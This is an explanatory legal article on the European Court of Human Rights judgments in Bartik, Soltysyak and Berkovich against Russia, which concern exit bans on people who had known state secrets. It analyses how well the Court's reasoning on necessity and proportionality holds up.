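# European Court of Human Rights Rulings on Travel Bans for People Who Have Held State Secrets

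## The right to leave a country and the Russian ban on former holders of secrets

Russia long barred people who had worked with top-secret information from travelling abroad, even for years after they left the job. In *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), *Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011) and *Berkovich and Others v. Russia* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights held that this violated the right to leave one's own country. The applicants had worked on rockets and air-defence weapons or served in the army and the security service, and most of them wanted to see relatives or go on holiday. *Bartik* was the first case brought to the Court in which knowledge of secrets was the only reason for a travel ban. The question has become topical again because China now limits the travel of some artificial intelligence researchers, who also have valuable knowledge.

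The Court belongs to the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states founded in 1949 that is separate from the European Union and much larger. The Council had forty-seven members when the Court decided *Berkovich*, including Russia, which was a member from 1996 until 2022. Every member must accept the European Convention on Human Rights (the Convention), a treaty that the first states signed in Rome in November 1950. The Court sits in Strasbourg and hears complaints from individuals against states, normally after they have tried that state's courts. Its judges cannot strike down a national law. They decide whether the state has violated the Convention and may award compensation, and a committee of the member governments then supervises how the state responds to the judgment.

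The original Convention contained no right to leave a country. The member states added one in Protocol No. 4, a supplementary treaty opened for signature on 16 September 1963. It came into force on 2 May 1968, as Nuria Arenas Hidalgo, a lecturer in international law, notes in *Liberty of Movement Within the Territory of a State*. A person can invoke the protocol only against a state that has ratified it. Greece, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Kingdom have not ratified it, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of Protocol No. 4* (2025). The Court's staff prepare the guide as a summary of the case law, and it does not bind the judges.

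### The text of Article 2

The second paragraph of Article 2 provides that "Everyone shall be free to leave any country, including his own." The word "everyone" covers foreigners, children and soldiers. The right extends to travel to any country willing to admit the traveller, so it does not entitle anyone to a visa.

Paragraph 3 allows a state to restrict the right if the restriction is "in accordance with law" and "necessary in a democratic society" for a permitted aim. The only permitted aims are to protect national security or public safety, to maintain *ordre public* (public order, in the broad sense used by continental lawyers), to prevent crime, and to protect health, morals or the rights and freedoms of others. A fourth paragraph allows looser restrictions "justified by the public interest", but these apply only to movement and residence inside a country. In war or a comparable emergency,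 Article 15 of the Convention also allows a state to suspend parts of its obligations, as far as the situation strictly requires.

An earlier draft of the list also included "economic welfare of the country", which the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly had proposed, but the committee of government experts that finished the text removed it. Some of the experts wanted to keep economic grounds for restricting movement inside a country, but according to the *Explanatory Report to Protocol No. 4* (1963), even they accepted that these could not apply to the right to leave. A government therefore cannot defend an exit ban (any measure that stops a person from leaving a country) by pointing to what its economy loses when skilled people go. It has to justify the ban on grounds of national security or another aim on the list.

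### The Court's questions, in order

When someone complains of an exit ban, the judges first ask whether the state interfered with the right to leave. They then ask whether the interference was in accordance with law, pursued a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society. If the interference had no basis in law, it is already a violation, and the judges do not need to consider its purpose.

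Authorities impose most exit bans by keeping or refusing a passport, and the Court settled in two cases unconnected with secrets that this is enough to restrict the right to leave. In *Baumann v. France* (2001), the French authorities took a man's passport while investigating other people. They never charged him or treated him as a witness, and they did not return the passport when he asked for it. The ban had a practical effect for only about a month, because another country then arrested him over something else, but the Court did not excuse it for being short. In *Napijalo v. Croatia* (2003), a customs officer fined a Croatian man for failing to declare some goods at the border. The fine was 200 kuna, according to the Court's earlier admissibility decision in the case, and the man did not have enough money on him. The officer kept his passport, and the authorities held it for more than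 two years without ever bringing proceedings over the fine.

From these cases the Court drew the rule, applied to Russia in *Bartik* (§ 36), that a measure interferes with the right to leave whenever it denies a person the use of an identity document that would have permitted him to leave "had he so wished". So the applicant need not have been turned back at an airport. A measure can also be an interference if some borders remain open. The Russian government pointed out that Soltysyak, the retired officer in the 2011 case, could cross into Ukraine or Kazakhstan with his internal identity document. The Court replied that he needed a passport for virtually every other country in the world (*Soltysyak*, § 37).

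A finding of interference does not decide the case, because an interference can be justified. By the time of *Berkovich*, the Russian government conceded that there was an interference. In *Peltonen v. Finland* (1995), Finland had refused a ten-year passport to a man who had moved to Sweden and evaded the draft. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened cases for the Court, treated the refusal as an interference but found it justified.

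The second question is whether the restriction is lawful, which takes more than a statute that mentions it. People must be able to find the law and reasonably foresee how it will affect them, and there must be safeguards against arbitrary use, normally including review by a court. According to the European Court of Human Rights' guide, that review should cover the measure's proportionality as well as its legality, and the authorities should periodically reconsider a long restriction. A strict judge could have decided the Russian cases on this question, but the Court did not. In *Bartik* (§ 41) it noted that Soviet and Russian statutes provided for the ban and went on to the next question. In *Berkovich* the applicants objected that the law set only a maximum length, so nobody could know in advance how long a ban would last, and the judges left the point to the last question (§§ 82-83). The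 Court found that only part of one ban lacked a legal basis. By the government's own account, Soltysyak's five years ended on 16 December 2008, yet officials had barred him from leaving the country until August 2009.

The Court found for Russia on the third question in all three judgments, accepting in a sentence or so that national security may be a legitimate aim for such a restriction. It usually reads the list of aims generously and seldom doubts the aim that a government puts forward. *Napijalo* was an exception, since the judges could find no aim at all behind the long retention of the passport.

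The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on the fourth question, whether the restriction is necessary in a democratic society. The restriction must meet what the Court calls a "pressing social need", and the national authorities must have given relevant and sufficient reasons for it. They have some latitude in judging this, but the Court has the last word. It mainly assesses proportionality, weighing the measure and the burden it puts on the person against the aim. In the Russian cases, it repeatedly considers whether the measure can achieve its aim at all (suitability) and whether a less restrictive one would have served. Under § 46 of *Bartik*, the interference must be "no greater than was necessary" and the measure "appropriate to achieve" its protective function. The judges also consider how carefully the national authorities examined the individual case, and how long and how heavily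 the restriction fell on the applicant.

### From Soviet exit control to the 1996 Act

The Russian ban was a remnant of a much larger Soviet system. Soviet citizens needed official permission to go abroad, in effect an exit visa. Vladimir Ryzhkov, a former member of the Russian parliament, writes in the opinion piece *Controlling Russians Through Travel Bans* (2014) that millions of people were told they could never leave, on the pretext that they might reveal state secrets. Ryzhkov gives no source for the number, and the word "pretext" reflects his view as a critic. Still, a refusal on grounds of secrecy is hard to contest, because the evidence for it is also secret.

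Besides restricting travel, the state censored letters in both directions and forbade unsupervised contact with foreigners inside the country, as the Court recounted in *Bartik* (§ 49). In May 1989 Bartik signed an undertaking at his rocket design agency to stay away from embassies and consulates and to have no contact with foreigners, directly or through others, unless his employer or the authorities agreed. In the same document he acknowledged the prohibition on travel abroad. Under a new undertaking, signed in January 1994, he had only to report contacts with foreigners outside his work and with relatives who lived abroad or planned to move there (§§ 8-9). The censorship of letters had ended as well. The travel ban remained after the other controls had been lifted or relaxed, and this became central to the Court's reasoning.

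In May 1991, seven months before it dissolved, the Soviet Union passed a law on entry and exit. The law required citizens to have a travel passport to leave the country, separate from the internal passport that Russians carry as identification at home. The authorities could refuse a travel passport to a person who knew state secrets. Employers had to warn people about this restriction when hiring them for secret work, and could give them access to secrets only after they had voluntarily signed a written contract. Anyone refused a passport could appeal to a government commission and then to a court.

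Russia replaced this law in August 1996 with its own Entry and Exit Act, a few months after it had joined the Council of Europe with a promise to end the ban. Article 27 of the Russian Constitution guarantees that everyone may freely leave the country, and section 2 of the new Act allowed the state to restrict a citizen's right to leave only on the grounds and by the procedure set out in the Act. But section 15 kept secrecy as one of those grounds. It applied to people who had had access to information classified as "especially important" or "top secret", the two highest grades, and who had signed an employment contract that provided for a temporary restriction on leaving.

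The ban ran from the date on which the person last handled such information, which could be well before they left the job. The contract could set a ban of up to five years from that date, and the Inter-agency Commission for the Protection of State Secrets could extend it to ten. Berkovich, an engineer at a state design bureau, last saw classified material in February 2004 and resigned that September. The authorities barred him from leaving the country until February 2009.

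Section 21 of the State Secrets Act of 1993 required people to consent to partial and temporary restrictions on their rights before they could receive access to state secrets. Under section 24, these restrictions could affect travel abroad for the period set in the contract, the right to spread information about the secrets, and the right to respect for private life.

Officials applying these provisions had to establish only that the person had had access and had signed. This made it a blanket ban, one that applies to everyone in a category whatever their circumstances or the purpose and length of the trip. The rules treated a weekend visit to a sick parent the same as permanent emigration. In 2012 Russia's Constitutional Court tried to soften the ban in a ruling on a complaint by Ilchenko, later one of the applicants in Strasbourg. The court upheld both statutes but read them as requiring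 more than past access. The authorities were also to consider the nature of the information, how confidential it still was, and the purpose of the trip (*Berkovich*, § 28).

### The Covenant and General Comment No. 27

Russia was also bound by the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main United Nations treaty on such rights. Article 12 of the Covenant states the right to leave any country in the same words as Protocol No. 4, whose drafters had consulted the draft Covenant. The Covenant's clause on restrictions differs slightly from the Protocol's. It lacks the phrase "in a democratic society", does not list the prevention of crime as a separate ground, and requires any restriction to be consistent with the other rights in the Covenant.

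The Human Rights Committee, the body of independent experts that monitors the Covenant, interpreted Article 12 in General Comment No. 27, adopted on 2 November 1999. General comments do not bind states as the treaty does, but they carry weight, and the Court quoted this one at length in *Bartik* (§ 30). In the Committee's view, the freedom to leave cannot depend on the purpose of the journey or the length of the stay, and it covers short trips as well as emigration (point 8). Because travel usually requires a passport, the right includes a right to obtain one (point 9). A restriction must be appropriate to its protective function, the least intrusive means that might achieve the result, and proportionate to the interest at stake (point 14).

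The Court drew on point 14 when it stated its own test in *Bartik* (§ 46). It adopted the Committee's phrase about measures being appropriate to their protective function, but not the one about the least intrusive instrument. The Court's own requirement that an interference be no greater than necessary overlaps with much of the omitted phrase. The summary of the test in *Berkovich* (§ 93) omits that requirement too, leaving little besides suitability. This focus on suitability made the judgments easier to reach, since a measure that cannot work fails without being compared with alternatives, but the cases therefore give less guidance about a ban that works to some degree.

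In point 16, the Committee gave the example of a state preventing someone from leaving "merely on the ground" that he or she holds state secrets, a restriction that would fail the tests of necessity and proportionality. The Court cited this in *Bartik* to support its own conclusion. The Russian rules, applied as written, closely fit the example, since they required only past access and a signature.

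The word "merely" leaves some room, however. A state that could show something further about the particular person or secret would fall outside the example and have to be judged on the general test. European practice allows for such cases. The Council of Europe's plain-language page *Protocol No. 4 to the Convention* includes the risk that a suspect may divulge state secrets among the acceptable reasons for restricting movement. The Committee did not say how much less than suspicion of an individual would be enough.

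## The three judgments and the people who brought them

Twelve men brought the three cases, one in *Bartik*, one in *Soltysyak* and ten in *Berkovich*. All of them lost in the Russian courts and won in Strasbourg, and every ban had expired by the time the Court ruled.

### Bartik

Arkadiy Bartik, a civilian, joined the Raduga design agency in 1977 and worked there on rocket and space devices. He led a team from November 1991, according to the European Court of Human Rights' admissibility decision in *Bartik v. Russia* (2004). On 14 August 1996 he handed in a "special briefcase", a seal, a notebook and workbooks containing top-secret information. The Russian government counted this as his last access, so the five-year ban ran until 14 August 2001. He resigned on 20 August 1996, a day after the new Entry and Exit Act came into force. The government said the Act required agencies to sign new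 contracts with staff who handled secrets, and that Raduga had not done so with Bartik because he left so soon.

His claim then went through every stage of the Russian system. On 24 January 1997 he applied for a travel passport at the passport office in Dubna, in the Moscow Region, because he wanted to visit his sick father in Germany. (The judgment dates the father's illness to early 1997, but the Court's 2004 decision dates it to 1999, after the refusal.) The office relied on his former employer, Raduga, which sent a recommendation on 20 February. On 17 March the office refused him a passport until 2001, in a one-sentence decision.

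Bartik complained to a government commission that reviewed such refusals. Eleven months later, on 24 February 1998, it told him by letter that it had unanimously upheld the ban, but gave no reasons.

He then went to the Moscow City Court, which did consider whether the documents he had used were still secret. The design enterprises did not answer enquiries about some of the documents, so the judges questioned Raduga's deputy director for security. He testified that the papers drawn up at Raduga were still top secret and that there was no reason to change their classification. The City Court upheld the ban on 24 September 1999, largely on this evidence (*Bartik*, § 15). The Supreme Court agreed on 9 November 1999, when more than half of the five years had passed.

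Bartik applied to Strasbourg on 23 February 2000. The dates could have been a problem, because the Convention took effect for Russia only on 5 May 1998, after both the passport office and the commission had turned him down. The Court can judge a state only for the time after the treaty binds it, although it may take account of earlier events that still matter, according to the European Court of Human Rights' guide. The judges did not discuss this in *Bartik*, probably because the Moscow courts' rulings and more than three years of the ban came after the Convention took effect. When the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, the body of member governments that supervises the Court's judgments, later summarised the case in *Resolution CM/ResDH(2019)165* (2019), it dated the denial of his right to travel to 1999.

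The ban ended in August 2001 while the case was pending. Bartik received a travel passport on 25 October 2001 and moved to the United States. In September 2004 the Court admitted his complaint about the right to leave. It rejected his complaint that the ban had kept him from comforting his father, which he had brought under Article 8 of the Convention, the right to private and family life. The judges said that he and his parents had lived apart since at least 1997, and that elderly parents were not part of his "core family" unless they depended on him. His case therefore rested only on the right to leave, which does not depend on the traveller's relationship to the person he wants to see.

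The Court delivered its judgment on 21 December 2006, almost seven years after Bartik applied. It noted that he had been unable to travel abroad for twenty-four years, from 1977 to 2001 (§ 51).

### Soltysyak

Sergey Soltysyak was an army officer who served from December 1983 at Baikonur, the space launch site in Kazakhstan that Russia rents and administers. In April 1986 he received clearance for top-secret information about rocket test launches, which covered the military unit responsible, the launch parameters and the results. He last had access to this information on 16 December 2003. He retired in 2004 on reaching the age limit, and the army took and destroyed his service travel document.

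He was born in Riga, where an aunt and uncle still lived. His father and brother were in Kiev, and his mother was buried in Ukraine. On 24 November 2004 he asked the Baikonur police for a travel passport. Almost six months later, on 11 May 2005, they told him that he could not leave Russia until August 2009.

The courts were much quicker. A military court rejected his complaint on 24 May, thirteen days after the refusal, and a higher military court upheld that ruling on 1 July. The judges reasoned that he had known secrets, that nobody had given him access to them against his will, and that, contrary to his claim, he did not need a travel passport to return from Kazakhstan to Russia. He could still enter Ukraine, so the ban mainly affected travel to Riga and farther abroad.

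Soltysyak's application to Strasbourg is dated 18 January 2005, four months before the refusal. He had just lost a dispute with the army over the title to his service flat, and the case probably began as a complaint about that. The Court dismissed the complaint about the flat in its judgment on the travel ban of 10 February 2011 (*Soltysyak*, §§ 57-59).

### The ten applicants in Berkovich

Gennadiy Berkovich had worked since 1973 at a state institute that designed air-defence weapons. *Berkovich v. Russia* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights' statement of facts from an early stage of the case, records that in December 1997 he signed an undertaking that included a five-year travel ban after his last access to state secrets. The institute nevertheless sent him abroad on business six times between 1993 and 2004. The Moscow City Court explained that the work had required him personally,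 and that the institute could not have sent colleagues who knew fewer secrets. The personnel department held his travel passport between trips. The institute kept the passport when he resigned, and in February 2005 it refused to return it.

He applied for a new one in July 2005 and was refused in December. The City Court upheld the refusal in June 2006, after hearing expert opinion that the information was still top secret, and the Supreme Court did the same in September. His application reached Strasbourg on 28 December 2006. The Court did not formally notify the Russian government of it until July 2012, and gave its judgment on 27 March 2018, joining his case to nine others.

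The other nine had served in the army or the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic security agency. The table lists the ten cases as they appear in *Berkovich and Others* (§§ 5-55 and 103-109). The awards show compensation for distress first, with legal and other costs after the plus sign.

| Applicant | Job | Left the job | End of the ban | Earlier trips abroad | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
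| Berkovich | Air-defence design institute | September 2004 | 26 February 2009 | Six business trips to France, China and Greece | €5,000 |
| Boldyrev | Army | February 2007 | 22 January 2012 | More than ten visits to his parents in Estonia | None (no claim) |
| Ilchenko | Army, General Headquarters | April 2009 | 13 February 2014 | No private trips mentioned; never used the passport he received in 2006 | €5,000 + €5,000 |
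| Litavrin | Army | October 2008 | 15 December 2011 | Holidays in 2004, 2005, 2006 and 2007 | €5,000 + €850 |
| Lytin | Army | May 2010 | 29 July 2014 | None mentioned | €5,000 + €106 |
| Khil | Army | February 2009 | 27 November 2012 | None mentioned | None (no claim) |
| Yenin | FSB | June 2011 | 28 July 2015 | None mentioned; the FSB kept his passport | €5,000 + €137 |
| Garkusha | FSB | October 2011 | 31 October 2016 | None mentioned | €5,000 + €2,500 |
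| Burnayev | FSB investigator | August 2012 | 19 May 2016 | Holiday in the United Arab Emirates in 2008 | €3,538 + €64 |
| Samasadkin | FSB, Komi region | May 2009 | 16 November 2012 | None mentioned | €4,000 + €42 |

Yenin had seen documents that apparently contained details of FSB informants. Burnayev had read a top-secret file about a theft that a Russian had committed inside Russia, and the FSB barred him from private travel for almost four years after he left his job. Garkusha's ban lasted more than twice as long as his service, which was a little over two years.

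The applicants mostly had ordinary reasons for wanting to travel. Ilchenko asked for a passport for "rest and recreation". Boldyrev wanted to see his ailing parents, and his mother died during the ban. Yenin had become a practising lawyer and hoped to represent clients abroad. After two military courts refused to lift or halve his ban, he took his case to Strasbourg, where he also represented Garkusha, who had lost in the same two courts.

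Ilchenko first wrote to Strasbourg in 2010 about his discharge from the army and the flat he said it owed him. He added a complaint about the travel ban only in February 2012, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Ilchenko v. Russia* (2012). By then he could cite both earlier judgments.

### Why nobody had to try the Commission first

The Russian government objected that Soltysyak, who had never applied to the Inter-agency Commission, had not first sought redress at home, as applicants must. It later raised the same objection against some of the applicants in *Berkovich*. The Court rejected it both times.

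Applicants have to exhaust only effective remedies, and in *Soltysyak* (§ 31) the judges found that the Commission was not one. An application to it was "no more than a petition" suggesting that a supervisory body use its powers if it saw fit. Any proceedings were between the Commission and the officials concerned. The person under the ban was not a party and was only told the result, so he had no personal right to make the state act. Russian law also let him go straight to court without applying to the Commission. Once two courts had examined the substance of his complaint and dismissed it, he had met the Convention's requirement (§ 32).

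The remedy did not exist when Berkovich applied for his passport. The Moscow City Court found that the Commission had held no hearings since June 2004 and that the government had disbanded it in March 2005, four months before his application. Russia later restored the remedy. The Russian Ministry of Justice's *Communication from the Russian Federation concerning the case of Berkovich and Others* (2019), a report to the Committee of Ministers, cites an April 2006 order by which two ministries and two intelligence agencies set up a commission for citizens' complaints about exit bans. The ministry distinguishes this body from the Inter-agency Commission for the Protection of State Secrets, which coordinates secrecy policy. The Court's later judgments appear to use the secrecy commission's name for the complaints body as well.

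People challenging a ban often had a better chance with the complaints commission than in the courts. The commission granted 79 per cent of appeals in 2006 and 221 out of 325 in 2012, its busiest year, according to *Russia says it's fulfilling its obligations as a member of the Council* (2019), for which the Russian news site Meduza went through the commission's annual reports. Someone who got his passport back in Moscow had little reason to complain to an international court, so the twelve men in Strasbourg are not a fair sample of everyone who challenged a ban.

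Still, the commission's record does not undermine the Court's finding, which concerned the applicant's legal position, not his chances of success. The commission had granted appeals freely but could stop doing so, and in the first ten months of 2019 it granted only 26 per cent. The Russian Ministry of Justice nonetheless described it that year as an effective remedy for many people, citing monthly meetings, decisions within three months and a rise in successful appeals from 29 in 2017 to 40 in 2018. The ministry also put refusals on grounds of secrecy at about 0.02 per cent of travel passports issued, which would be roughly a thousand a year. That figure leaves out people who knew of the ban and did not apply.

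Two later complaints suggest that applicants could count on little help from the Commission or their former employers. In May 2018, British immigration officers at Gatwick airport took the passport of Oleg Popov, a retired police officer with a heart condition, because the Russian authorities had listed it with Interpol as lost or stolen. That November the Commission upheld his exit ban but recommended that the Moscow police consider allowing him one visit to a clinic in Munich. Nothing seems to have come of the recommendation, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Popov v. Russia* (2020), which summarises his account of the facts.

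Aleksey Sedykh, a prison officer, was under a one-year travel ban when he retired in October 2018. He asked his superiors to waive it so that he could visit a sick uncle in Finland, and they responded by imposing a five-year ban. He told the Court that the Commission had upheld that ban until July 2023 (European Court of Human Rights, *Sedykh v. Russia*, 2020).

### Why an expired ban still counted

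Only a "victim" of a violation can bring a case. The Russian government argued that Bartik no longer qualified because he had settled in the United States. The Court held that a person stops being a victim only if the national authorities acknowledge the violation, openly or in substance, and then make up for it. Giving Bartik a passport did not meet this test, because he got it only after the full five years, no Russian authority had admitted that the ban was wrong, and nobody had compensated him (*Bartik*, §§ 33-34).

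The government raised a similar objection against Berkovich. He had received a passport in April 2009 and had since visited Egypt, China, Greece, Croatia and Italy without telling the Court, which the government called an abuse of the right to complain. The judges answered that his complaint concerned the years before February 2009, so his later holidays had no bearing on it. They also saw no sign that he had meant to mislead them (*Berkovich*, § 75).

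Applicants then had six months to apply to the Court, and Samasadkin applied on 28 November 2013, about a year after his ban had ended and his passport had arrived. The Court counted the six months from the last Russian court ruling, on 30 May 2013, so he had applied two days before the deadline. The government also objected that he had contested the refusal of a passport and not the ban behind it. The judges treated the two as inseparable because the refusal followed directly from the ban (§§ 70-73).

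These bans normally lasted five years at most, and the three cases took between six and eleven years in Strasbourg. If complaints had lapsed when the bans ended, the Court would never have reached a judgment on any of the twelve complaints, and such bans would have been almost impossible to challenge. The delay also made winning less useful, as none of the applicants travelled any earlier because they won.

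### The outcomes and the money

Seven judges heard each case and unanimously found a violation of the right to leave. They included the judge elected for Russia, who was Anatoly Kovler in *Bartik* and *Soltysyak* and Dmitry Dedov in *Berkovich*.

The Court awarded Bartik the €3,000 he had claimed for distress, and €1,600 for costs. Soltysyak asked for €5,000 and also received €3,000, with €850 for costs. In *Berkovich* the government urged the judges not to go above these amounts, but they awarded up to €5,000 without explaining the increase. Berkovich and Ilchenko each asked for €10,000 and received half. Burnayev and Samasadkin asked for less than €5,000 and received what they claimed.

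The Court was less willing to compensate financial losses. Yenin sought €21,395 for foreign work he said he had missed, but the government replied that he had no licence to practise abroad and that his figures were speculative. Samasadkin sought €223.72 for a travel voucher he could not use, which the government said he had received free of charge. The Court rejected both claims because they did not reflect actual losses. It awarded Burnayev €64 in costs, although the government objected that he had sent his application by DHL when Russian Post was cheaper.

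The ten cases cost Russia a little over €46,000. It paid between August and December 2018, and by October 2019 all ten men held valid travel passports, according to the Ministry of Justice. Russia had also paid Bartik late, with interest. In July 2019 the Committee of Ministers closed its supervision of *Bartik* and *Soltysyak* because neither man was still under a ban. It left the question of changing the law to its supervision of *Berkovich*.

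The bans continued. In March 2020 the Court notified the Russian government of a complaint by Andrey Baranov, a former FSB officer whom the service had barred from leaving Russia until 2021. The European Court of Human Rights' *Baranov v. Russia* (2020) describes the complaint as a "follow-up case" to *Berkovich*.

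## Whether a travel ban keeps a secret

The Court decided all three cases mainly on one argument: a travel ban does not protect secrets in a country whose people are otherwise free to communicate with foreigners. The judges set it out in a single paragraph of *Bartik* (§ 49) and quoted that paragraph in both later judgments. The Russian government had told them that the ban served national security and the interests of the state, but not how it did so, and they had to work out its purpose for themselves. Their reasoning runs as follows:

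1. The purpose of the ban was to stop people who knew secrets from passing them to foreigners.
2. It could do this in Soviet times because the state also censored letters and forbade unsupervised contact with foreigners.
3. Russia has since given up both of those controls.
4. A person who wants to pass on a secret can therefore do so without leaving the country.
5. So a ban on private travel no longer protects secrets, and the link between the measure and its aim is missing.

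If this is right, the value of the secret hardly matters, because a state cannot restrict someone's freedom for the sake of security when doing so adds nothing to security. The judges could rule for Bartik without questioning the Moscow courts' finding that his rocket papers were still top secret.

### How well the steps hold

The judges treated the ban as a way to stop people who want to disclose secrets. But secrets can also leak against a person's will, when someone kidnaps or blackmails them or searches their luggage. The Court held that the ban fails "in so far as" Russia meant it to stop the applicant from communicating information to foreigners, so a government could still make a new argument by giving a different purpose, as Russia did in the two later cases.

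The judges cited no source for their account of the Soviet system, though it is plausible. Even under that system, Adolf Tolkachev, a radar engineer at a Soviet design bureau, gave the CIA thousands of pages of secret documents in Moscow between 1979 and 1985. His case supports the Court's view that a determined person does not need to travel to pass on secrets. But he had to approach the Americans for about two years before he got a first meeting, partly because they feared a KGB trap. The Soviet controls made spying slower and more dangerous even though they did not prevent it.

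The claim that Russia gave up the old controls is well supported for people who have left their jobs. After Bartik left, the undertaking he had signed in 1994 required him only to keep the secrets and to report any attempt by outsiders to get them from him (§ 9). He no longer had to report private contacts with foreigners, so he could have met regularly with a foreign rocket engineer without telling anyone.

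However, a state that no longer censors everyone's letters can still watch particular people. The Russian security service can follow and arrest a suspect in Moscow but not in Berlin. Travel therefore makes it easier to hand over secrets in person and unobserved. For example, John Walker, a retired American naval communications specialist who ran a spy ring for the Soviet Union, flew to Vienna to meet his KGB handlers. The Court answered in *Soltysyak* (§ 52) that the applicant could pass on what he knew in many ways that required neither his presence abroad nor "direct physical contact with anyone". This is convincing for launch parameters and test results, which fit into a message.

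The last step in the judges' reasoning is the weakest. Closing one way to leak a secret may still help protect it, even if other ways remain. The judges first find that the need for the ban "became less obvious" after the Soviet controls ended, and a sentence later they conclude that it "fails to achieve the protective function previously assigned to it". They do not explain how they got from the weaker statement to the stronger one.

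The Court probably relied on the burden of proof. The paragraph opens by noting that the government had not indicated how the ban served national security, and in both later cases the judges found nothing in Russia's submissions to change their minds. On this reading, the Court held only that Russia had not shown that this ban protected secrets, not that exit bans never do. In eighteen years of litigation, the Russian government apparently never gave the judges an example of a secret lost through a former employee's private trip. A government that documented such cases would have a better argument than Russia's, although by 2011 the Court was asking for a "particularly compelling justification" because no other member state still had such a ban.

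### Abduction and pressure abroad

In *Soltysyak* the government argued that a state finds it harder to protect its citizens abroad, and that Soltysyak's knowledge of military research could reach foreign intelligence services, terrorists or extremists (§ 46). The Court took this as a claim that somebody would abduct him, and dismissed it as "mere conjecture" (§ 52). The ban covered everyone who had had access to such secrets, so officials had no reason to assess the risk to Soltysyak himself, and nobody had done so.

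This objection differs from the one in *Bartik*. A ban can at least protect a man from kidnappers who operate only abroad. Russia lost the point because it had no evidence of the danger, but a government can supply such evidence.

The Court's reply also did not address the risk that someone might be recruited while abroad. Its summary of Russia's submissions does not mention abduction, only the difficulty of protecting people abroad and the organisations that might obtain the information. A traveller may run short of money, get into trouble with the local police or befriend someone who secretly works for a foreign intelligence service, and the service can arrange all of this more easily on its own territory. Once recruited, he could send the secrets from his flat in Moscow. The Court's argument assumes that the person already wants to disclose secrets, but the trip may be the reason he decides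 to.

It is hard to tell how much the risk of recruitment abroad matters, because foreign services also recruit inside Russia, through embassies, visiting businessmen and the internet, and a former officer's debts make him vulnerable at home too. Bartik's undertaking to report approaches restricted him less than a five-year ban, though it relied on his honesty. A security service can reasonably worry about recruitment abroad, but that is a poor reason to keep every former employee at home without asking who is likely to be approached, or where.

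### Free to travel while the knowledge was fresh

In *Berkovich*, the Russian government made the safety argument again (§ 87), this time citing earlier judgments in which the Court had accepted the needs of national security, among them *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), on secret surveillance. The applicants answered that the government had shown no connection between "highly sophisticated forms of espionage and terrorism" and their own cases (§ 90). The judges agreed that a "string of references" to national security did not make the claim credible. *Klass* was also a poor fit for Russia's argument, because a state can monitor a suspect's communications without forbidding him to travel.

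The judges then called the safety argument "disingenuous" (§ 94). They reasoned that if Russia had feared for these men abroad, it should have feared most while they were still handling current secrets, yet that was when it restricted them least. Berkovich went abroad on business, and Boldyrev, Litavrin and Burnayev made private trips. Litavrin had received his passport with the consent of both his commander and the FSB (§ 30). In a single document in October 2010, Ilchenko's old department decided that he could not travel privately until 2014 but had no objection to his going abroad on missions for organisations affiliated with the Ministry of Defence (§ 26). Russia restricted only private travel after the job ended, and the government did not explain why (§ 95).

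A state could have reasons to allow travel during service or on official business but restrict it otherwise. A serving officer has a salary, a career and a pension to lose, and his superiors know where he is going and can question him when he returns. Before each trip to Estonia, Boldyrev had to submit a report giving its purpose, dates and means of transport (§ 15). After he left the army, his superiors had much less control over him. A state may also reasonably accept a risk for an arms negotiation that it would not accept for a holiday. The Moscow City Court used roughly this reasoning to excuse Berkovich's business trips.

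But the need for business trips cannot explain the holidays that Litavrin and Burnayev took. A better explanation is that serving officers were supervised, which shows that Russia already had a less restrictive means. If a written report was enough for an officer with current secrets, the authorities could at least have tried it for a pensioner. They would have needed a way to enforce it, perhaps by withholding part of a pension, but that would still have been a lighter burden than five years without a passport.

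The inconsistency shows that Russian officials did not believe in the danger their lawyers described. The danger could still have been real, and the evidence of inconsistency comes from the records of about half the men. A government that also barred its serving staff from travelling would avoid this criticism, but it would restrict many more people, and for longer.

### Three harder cases

All twelve applicants had knowledge in their heads, and nobody showed that any of them planned to sell it. A case with evidence of such a plan would be harder.

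The Court observed in *Bartik* (§ 47) that the applicant had handed in all his classified material before he asked for a passport, so the ban could affect only what he remembered. A retired engineer who tried to board a plane with a prototype guidance component in his suitcase would be in a different position. He cannot email the component, and the border is a sensible place to stop it, so the missing-link argument does not help him. But the Court also requires that an interference be no greater than necessary, and customs officers can take the component and let him fly. If they think he meant to sell it, the police can investigate him, and the prevention of crime is a separate permitted aim.

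The Court's reasoning is less convincing if the engineer is carrying a memory stick full of classified drawings. He could have sent the drawings from home, so by the same logic it would be pointless to take the stick from him at the airport. Hardly any government would accept that, and the judges probably would not either. The argument works as an objection to confining a person for years, but a general rule that a precaution is useless whenever someone could get round it would rule out most precautions.

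Suppose that a security service has reliable intelligence that a foreign group plans to kidnap a particular missile designer. The objection in *Soltysyak* would not apply, because the danger has been assessed and is no longer conjecture. A travel ban would also protect her, at least from a group that cannot operate in her own country. The dispute would then be about whether a milder measure would be enough, such as a warning, an escort, or a ban on only the region where the group is active. The Court has shown some sympathy for regional bans, remarking in *Berkovich* (§ 98) that restrictions on travel to zones of military hostilities "may be called for as a measure of precaution". But according to the Court's guide, a measure that only limits a person's choice of destination must pass the same necessity test as a complete ban.

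The judges have not settled whose safety would count. If the state wants to protect the designer herself, she can reply that the risk is hers to take. The nearest precedent is *Nordblad v. Sweden* (1993), in which the former European Commission of Human Rights accepted limits on the travel of a mentally ill person who had no arrangements for care at the destination (*Bartik*, § 38). That person's situation was very different from that of a healthy engineer who knows the danger. If the state wants to protect the secret, her willingness to take the risk is no defence, because the secret is not hers to put at risk. Russia ran the two aims together. Another government would do better to separate them and rely on protecting the secret.

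Suppose a weapons designer resigns because a foreign weapons programme has offered him a job. The Court's central claim, that he could do the same damage from home, is at its weakest here. He could send a test result in a message, but he could not easily send his years of experience in finding out why designs fail. He would pass that on by working beside foreign engineers every day, and he could do only some of this by video call. The foreign government may want him there in person for this reason, which is also why his own government wants to stop him from going.

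The three judgments do not decide his case. The Court repeatedly confined its reasoning to travel "for private purposes", and Russia did not dispute that Bartik only wanted to visit his father. Bartik later settled in the United States, but the government did not use this to defend the ban. The judges also noted, without criticising or approving it, that a few member states still restricted permanent emigration by people who had known secrets. But under the General Comment they relied on, the freedom to leave may not depend on the purpose of the journey.

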